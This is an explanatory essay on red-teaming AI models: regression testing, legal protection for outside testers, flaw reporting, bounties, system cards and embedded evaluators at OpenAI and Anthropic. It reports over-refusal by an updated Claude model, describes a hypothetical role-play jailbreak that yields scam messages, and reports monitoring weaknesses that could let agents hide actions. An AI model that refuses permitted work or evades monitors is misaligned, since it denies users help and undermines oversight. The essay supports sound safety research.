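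A deployer can make this repair only if it has the model's parameters. If it trains the model through a developer's online service, it depends on the developer to make the repair. Either way, the deployer should repeat the developer's safety tests after training, because the published results are for the model before that training.

### A before-and-after checklist

Testers should run each prompt several times on both the old and new versions of the model, with the same settings and judges. They should then count the prompts whose result changed, because the average refusal rate can stay the same even if the new version refuses 50 requests that the old one allowed and allows 50 others that it refused.

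*RefusalBench* did this for Claude. In 703 matched tries, Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered once where 4.6 had refused. If the update had made no difference, changes in each direction would be about equally common. McNemar's test measures the imbalance as (|112 − 1| − 1)² / (112 + 1), which is about 107. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, there were three changes in each direction. Repeated tries of one prompt aren't independent, so counting whole prompts is safer. By that count, 23 prompts became mostly refused between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and none went the other way.

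| What to run on both versions | What would count as damage |
| --- | --- |
| The original attack, new variations and attacks from earlier rounds | A variation works, or an old fault returns |
| Harmless requests that resemble the attack | More refusals, or answers too vague to use |
| A random sample of ordinary requests | Any rise in refusals, especially if one subject accounts for most of it |
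| Harmful requests on unrelated subjects | Fewer refusals |
| Matched requests in other languages and dialects, or about other groups | A gap between groups that the old version didn't have |
| Long conversations | Behaviour that gets worse after many turns |
| Questions that test accuracy, usefulness and tone | More errors, or more flattery, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update |
| The model alone, then the complete product | A change in one layer that the other layer hides |
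| The deployer's own tasks, after any further training | A step that used to work and now fails |

Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much damage would stop the release. Otherwise, people who have spent weeks on a repair are likely to find reasons to accept its side effects. A small emergency patch to a filter may not justify the whole list, but testers can run the first three rows in a few hours and the rest after the patch is in place.

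### Who pays for each kind of error

When a safeguard misses a harmful request, the victim may be someone who has never used the product, such as the target of a scam. Blocking a harmless request affects the user instead. Most people then have to reword the question or try another chatbot, but a person in crisis may give up, and a researcher may lose a week. Needless refusals also bring deployers complaints and lose them customers.

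A single answer that helped a poisoner would make headlines and might lead to a lawsuit, while 38,000 needless refusals cause small annoyances that nobody adds up. This gives developers a reason to be too strict about the harms that newspapers cover. Competition discourages this, since customers leave a product that refuses too much, but a small group of chemists or Khmer speakers has little effect on a company's revenue.

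People from these groups rarely get to decide what is acceptable. Anthropic's researchers set the limits themselves when they tuned the company's 2025 filters. For instance, they let the filters refuse up to 5% of single-message requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and add up to 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench. OpenAI did hear from some affected users when it tested ChatGPT agent, because some of its biology experts complained about needless refusals.

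Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* for consulting such people much earlier and more widely. They point to a process from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, that first identifies which groups a system is most likely to harm and then decides how closely to involve them. They also want field tests, in which people use a system for their normal work, to measure how often the failures that red teams find occur in practice. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no trial showing that this approach works better, and field tests are too slow for an urgent repair. But a developer that plans to tighten a biology filter could give 20 working biologists the new version for a week, then ask them which refusals slowed their work and which they would accept for the sake of safety.

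## Legal protection for outside testers and channels for reporting flaws

Anyone with an account can attack a released model, and some useful findings have come from people no developer hired. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including attacks in languages with little training text and a way to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. Hired testers work under a contract that sets out what they may do and, often, what they must keep secret, while uninvited testers have only the standard customer terms, which usually forbid such testing.

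### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty is losing the account. A developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and its terms of service let it suspend anyone who breaks the policy. A red-teamer who asks for a phishing email breaks the policy just as a fraudster does, and the company's monitoring may not distinguish between them. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, companies' rules did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to look for threats to national security. Companies have suspended some researchers without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model.

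The company could also sue for breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of bans and lawsuits delays research, pushes people towards milder subjects and leads some to share findings only with friends. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which show that the fear exists but not how much research it has prevented.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law, so that people who are allowed to use a system don't violate it merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A tester who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker defense. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, meaning tests for a security flaw that are designed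 to avoid harm and used mainly to improve safety. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a test for racial bias, which might not count as a search for a security flaw.

Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and good-faith security research already has one. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. In October 2024 the Office advised against it, and the Librarian followed that advice. The Office reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. That seems right, since a company could still suspend a researcher's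 account. The refusal didn't make red-teaming illegal. Typing a clever prompt may not count as getting around a lock, but researchers can't be sure until a court decides.

### Promises not to sue or ban

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for legal and technical safe harbors to protect testers who act in good faith. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for finding and reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend that person's account. Researchers need both because a company can stop a project by closing an account, even if it never sues.

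Because a fraudster could claim to be a researcher, the proposal is for universities or nonprofits to vet researchers and authorise their accounts, or for companies to give suspended researchers an explanation and a fair appeal. Appeals would reduce security little, since a company could keep its automatic bans, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting. Vetting avoids the delay but favours people with institutional backing. Longpre and colleagues complain of similar favouritism in the companies' own access programmes, where many applicants have the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps.

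More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the idea. Many of the companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers whose policies its researchers had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to safety research. A tester who tricked a chatbot into revealing another customer's data was therefore likely to be better protected than one who tricked it into explaining how to make a weapon.

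*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the main channels for reporting flaws and found that the rules were still confusing. OpenAI had more than one channel for the same kind of problem. Google divided prompt-based attacks into four categories, accepted three in its reward programme and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Promises of legal protection are usually tied to a particular programme and its rules, so a tester who can't tell which programme covers a flaw may not know whether the promise applies. The paper nonetheless describes safe harbors as essential.

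### Testing for images of child abuse

A company can promise not to sue or ban a tester, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. This makes sexual images of children the hardest case. To show that an image generator will produce them, a tester would normally have to generate one, and in many countries making or keeping such an image is an offence even if the child isn't real. Sending it to the developer as evidence may be another offence.

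The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) puts the increase at 26,385%, which implies that the charity identified only 13 the year before. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says existing law either blocks companies from testing whether AI models can produce this material or exposes them to serious legal risk if they do, so developers can't find out when their safeguards fail.

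In Britain, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow a minister to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the amendments behind these sections to the House of Lords in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

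The Act doesn't name the testers. The government plans to admit technology companies and child-safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, and government officials may also qualify. Parliament must approve the regulations, but the minister then decides on each tester without a vote.

The defence can cover offences of making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. It can also cover a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison. That offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, though making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal. These offences all concern sexual, obscene or indecent material, so the defence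 does not cover someone who tests whether a model will give bomb-making instructions.

The list has a gap even for sexual material. It omits the offence in section 99 of the Act, in force since June 2026, of making, adapting or supplying a tool for producing fake intimate images. Most testers wouldn't need that offence to be listed, because they neither make nor supply the tool. But a red-teamer who retrains an open model to see how easily it learns to undress people in images might be adapting one. The minister can add offences to the list by regulation.

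The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. Regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Ministers have yet to settle the details, but PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing.

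Ministers have had the power to make these regulations since 29 June 2026, but the defence is available only once the regulations are in force and the minister has authorised the testers. Until then, testers face the ordinary criminal law.

The scheme allows testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, published by UK Parliament, would have made online services assess the risk that people could use them to create abuse images. Services regulated under Britain's online safety law would have had to report any risk to the regulator, Ofcom, within two working days. The enacted section on image generators doesn't contain this duty, so a developer can avoid both the expense of testing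 and an unwelcome result by never applying. Kidron's version has a practical advantage over compulsory testing because a company can assess much of the risk without making illegal images.

The United States has no comparable scheme. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess sexual images of real children, or computer-generated images indistinguishable from them. A person with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This might help someone who came across an image by accident, but not a team that sets out to run a thousand prompts. Courts are still working out how far the constitution lets the government punish private possession of wholly invented images, so a company can't be sure it would protect their testers.

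Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued that Congress should protect developers who test their models for this material in good faith, an idea that attracted more attention after the Grok scandal. The main objection is that an offender could pose as a tester. An honest tester's images could also leak or resemble a real child, and a company might use its protected tests to excuse releasing a carelessly made product. Britain guards fairly well against false testers by requiring permission beforehand, so that testers can't simply claim good faith after an arrest. Congress could keep companies from using tests as an excuse by protecting only the test and leaving companies liable for what their customers produce.

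Developers can test parts of the system without making an illegal image. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter accepts a forbidden request. They can also test whether a model produces adult sexual images and, separately, ordinary pictures of children, since a model that does both may be able to combine them. These tests can expose a weak filter or a dangerous combination of abilities, but they don't prove that the whole system would refuse.

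### From report to publication

With most other flaws, the tester can legally hand over the evidence and then has to decide whom to tell. Computer security has for decades used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. This procedure works less smoothly for AI. In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds that a certain kind of role-play gets a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam in 7 of 50 attempts.

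The first step is a report that includes the full conversation, the number of attempts, and exactly what the researcher was using. "Claude", for example, could mean any of several models in different versions and modes, reached through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The report should also give the location, since local laws differ.

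The developer then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. An engineer who follows the steps for a typical software bug will usually see it happen, but the scam trick works only 14% of the time. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 22% chance (0.86^10) of seeing only refusals. With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. A developer that closes reports after a few failed attempts will dismiss reports of real flaws.

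Even if the trick works, the tester and the developer may disagree about whether it matters, which happens less often with software bugs. The developer may reply that the scam messages are no worse than those in a novel. The tester should say which of the developer's policies the answer breaks, and the developer should refer to the same policy if it rejects the report.

A software company can often correct the faulty line of code and show that the old attack no longer works, but an AI developer that blocks a role-play attack with a filter in a day may then find that a slightly different story gets through. A tester who waits for a perfect repair before publishing might never publish. The tester and developer can instead agree in advance on a test the repair must pass, for example that no more than 1 in 100 new variations succeeds and that refusals of harmless role-play don't increase noticeably.

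The same trick may also work on other companies' models, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Each affected developer needs to know, and so do deployers who could add their own filter. In computer security, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them and arrange a common publication date. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, so the researcher might have to fill in a separate form for every company.

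The last step is publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to release a repair. A fixed period suits AI flaws less well, because adding a filter may take a day while retraining a model may take months, but a deadline still prevents a company from delaying publication indefinitely. If the repair isn't finished by the deadline, the researcher can describe the flaw and how often the attack works while withholding the exact prompts.

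### One report for many companies

Overlapping groups of researchers have published two proposals for making this process easier. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a position paper whose first author is again Longpre, calls for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbors, and a shared system for distributing reports to everyone affected. It doesn't report a trial of these measures.

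FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is an attempt to build the shared system. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Testers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

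The resulting form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw does involve such material, the process stops and the tester gets advice on which authorities to contact. Otherwise the form shows only the questions relevant to the case. Six answers are compulsory, and the longest version has 30 fields.

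The system then produces a machine-readable report. The tester can only download it, or can also choose to send it to developers, government agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a large collection of reports of unfixed flaws. Recipients will still hold copies, and the designers warn that someone could abuse the distribution system if access to it is poorly controlled.

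The evidence so far concerns how easy the form is to use. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They pointed out ambiguous terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option, and the designers made changes in response. The designers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or quicker repairs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all worked with them, which is encouraging, but easier reporting could still achieve little if developers agree to receive reports and then don't act on them.

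### What bounties buy

Many companies pay bounties for reported flaws, and reports of security flaws tend to earn more than reports of harmful answers. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the top reward in its general programme to $100,000 for exceptional security findings. When it launched the programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying that problems with a model's safety are seldom separate bugs that a company can fix directly. Google's AI programme of October 2025 offered up to $30,000, including bonuses, and also excluded most jailbreaks that only produce bad content.

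Developers have set up separate contests for the jailbreaks that worry them most, such as Anthropic's $15,000 challenge to get past its early filters. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval, and those it accepted had to sign an agreement covering their prompts, the answers and everything they found.

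These contests suit both sides because the winner is fairly easy to decide. A finding such as "the model gives worse advice in Khmer" is harder to price, because proving it may take hundreds of comparisons and the company can dispute its importance. Bounties therefore draw testers towards the kinds of harm that companies can define in advance. They also pay the first person to find something, which gives testers a reason not to help one another.

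A tester should compare reporting channels' conditions as well as their rewards. The next table shows the conditions that Longpre and colleagues found in four developer channels, some of which pay no reward.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure allowed | Coordination with other organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
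| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the last two columns means only that the arrangement allows for it, however often it happens. Disclosure may also require the company's consent. Under the 2023 terms of OpenAI's general programme, testers had to keep a flaw secret until the company approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI's form for harmful content has the most restrictive terms of the four, although its users may be reporting an answer that has already hurt someone.

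A total ban on publication is worth more to a developer than a temporary one, and testers should count it as part of what they give in exchange for payment. A tester who takes $25,000 and agrees to a total ban gives up the main way to put pressure on a company that ignores the finding.

### Whether to publish an attack

The case for secrecy is stronger for some AI flaws than for most software bugs. Using a published software flaw may require programming skill, but anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot. A patch can make a software attack useless within days, whereas people may keep finding working variations of a published prompt. And if people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can't repair their copies.

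One argument for publishing flaws is that companies have reasons to delay fixing them. Retraining costs money, and a flaw that nobody knows about loses a company few sales. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. AI developers can probably add a filter just as quickly, but publicity doesn't make a difficult retraining problem easy, so it may have less effect on flaws in the model itself.

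Secrecy also keeps other developers from checking for the same weakness, customers from protecting themselves, and researchers from testing whether the announced repair works. It may hide little from attackers, who also look for jailbreaks and often share them on social media. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers without clear guidance may share too much or too little.

In nearly every case, a researcher can reveal at the deadline that a flaw exists, how serious it is and how long the company has known, but give the exact prompt only to affected developers and a few independent testers who can verify it. This keeps most of the pressure on the company while avoiding most of the danger, which comes from the prompt. If the prompt merely makes a chatbot swear, there is little reason to withhold anything. If it produces working instructions for a pathogen, even a general description of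 the method may help someone who wants to cause harm, and the researcher should go to a government institute before publishing.

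## Publishing the results and letting outsiders check them

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card is the only account of the red-teaming that most customers will see, and the company selling the model writes it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), system cards often mention test results but can give little detail about how the testers reached them.

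### What a reader needs to know

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. Because red-teaming leads to fixes, readers also need to know what happened to each serious finding after the test.

| What to look for | A useful answer | What can go wrong without it |
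| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The model, its settings and the filters around it | Readers apply a result for one version to another |
| Scope | The harms, languages and kinds of attack that the team tried | A harm that nobody tested for looks like a harm that nobody found |
| Testers | Their expertise, their employer and who paid them | Readers can't tell whether the testers would recognise a dangerous answer or feel free to report it |
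| Time | The number of working days, and how long before release | A rushed test looks as thorough as a long one |
| Access | What the testers could see and change | Attacks may have failed only because the testers lacked the tools |
| Findings | What failed, how badly, and in how many attempts | A lucky attack looks the same as a reliable one |
| Repairs | What the developer changed for each serious finding, or why it changed nothing | "We addressed the issues" could mean almost anything |
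| Retests | Who tried the attack again, and on which version | The fault may still be there |
| Omissions | What the developer removed from the text, and what the testers couldn't examine | Readers mistake a partial account for a full one |

A result also needs a margin of error. ISED calculates that a model passing 83 of 100 test questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that passes 87 may be no better.

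*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as activations. White-box access lets testers examine everything and train the model further. Charnock and colleagues argue that with more access, testers miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to exaggerate the ones they find. More access also takes up the developer's staff time and raises the risk of leaks.

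It is reasonable to leave some details out of published results. ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous technical information, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that might end up in a future model's training data. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer.

### Checking OpenAI and Anthropic against the list

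OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card dates from July 2026, does fairly well on the first few items, partly because outside testers described their own work. The evaluation group Apollo Research reports in *Scheming research* that it looked for deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend). It compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with copies saved before release.

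METR (2026) tested how well Sol handled software tasks. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw reasoning that Sol writes before it answers. METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers therefore know much about what METR tested and what access it had, but not what the post would have said if OpenAI had not had to approve it.

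The later items are often harder to fill in. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, for example, OpenAI didn't say how many of the biology experts' most serious reports led to a fix.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave detailed findings from its biology exercise but, as Mowshowitz complained, did not clearly state what result would have crossed the next threshold. METR assessed another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, only for whether it could speed up AI research, and warned readers that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that METR did this work unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, whereas OpenAI had final approval in the Sol test.

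Both companies give outside evaluators little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. It reported this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

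### The American report that stayed private

Governments withhold results too. In October 2024 NIST ran a red-teaming exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Wired reported in August 2025 that testers had spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found that some risk categories in NIST's guidance were too vague to be useful.

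NIST had a finished report by the end of the Biden administration but didn't publish it. Anonymous sources told Wired that the agency held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

If they are right, developers lost evidence about a guide that many of them use to decide what to test. The volunteers also gave up their time for findings that the public never saw. Because NIST had not promised before the exercise to publish by a fixed date, officials could keep the report private by doing nothing. If it had, they would have needed to explain a decision not to publish.

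### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR published a review of the section on this risk, for which Anthropic had shared non-public material. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

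Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get reliable estimates from such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer would change the result by five percentage points. More broadly, METR objected that the argument had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

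METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This was a good decision, because someone who read only a corrected report would never learn about the miscounted answer. An outsider could check a system card's red-teaming claims in the same way, by asking whether the attacks it describes are enough to support the claim that the model is safe.

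### Two investigations inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, carried out two investigations at OpenAI. The better known one concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI on this investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

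METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. For instance, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

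METR writes with unusual frankness that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this pressure affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions. The report did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

The other investigation, from 21 July to 11 August, tested how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report.

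The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could again redact sensitive information, but this time METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. This is a serious limitation because readers can't allow for redactions they don't know about. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI told the outside testers that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The statement also doesn't cover any vulnerabilities outside those safeguards. The testers already know the attacks, so they could check the repairs in a short return visit. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while they tested it, which is another reason to check. OpenAI has since reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a broader test of its monitoring, which could include this check if both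 agree.

### Promises about access and publication

Both investigations were temporary. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported their "editorial independence".

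Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted more control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

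Trade secrets complicate publication because the facts a developer wants to keep from competitors can also matter for safety. If a change in training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, competitors would want to know about it, and so would anyone assessing the danger.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to the September promises. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the third, has similar publishing rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

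Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a sensible compromise because it protects secrets but lets METR embarrass Anthropic for hiding a result.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments published by Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process. Bank examiners also act for a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

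### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was negotiating with its own evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said his superiors told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

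OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information that went beyond what the three researchers had described. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specifics.

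The Wall Street Journal later gave a fuller account, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs, partly through disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny breaking any rules.

Neither side has made enough public for outsiders to tell who is right. A company may dismiss someone for leaking trade secrets or use the leak as a pretext. Either way, the dispute harms outside reviews, because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

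A clear written rule would reduce this fear because employees would know roughly what is safe to say. Under Anthropic's rule, for example, staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table compares them with Anthropic's two embedded evaluators. The OpenAI terms come mainly from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes and summarises.

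| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies of the model, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
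| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, alignment tests, their results and approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
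| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access planned; details unsettled in early October | Also unsettled in early October |

Apollo's work includes checking the claim that strong red-team attacks don't get OpenAI's models to undermine the company. Apollo will also look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, that models attempted it during internal use, or that it could go undetected. An outside check should help OpenAI, because its own red team has an interest in believing that its attacks were strong enough.

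Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. This might well deter an employee who wanted to report a hidden failure.

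Many safety researchers said the terms fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for giving the evaluators very different amounts of time and access. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

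OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI tied the access to "what each evaluation needs" and linked the programme to a voluntary accord signed at the White House.

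The critics are right about the pledge. An employee with a list of approved colleagues, no access to company messages and a six-week assignment would not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI concedes that METR's first assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

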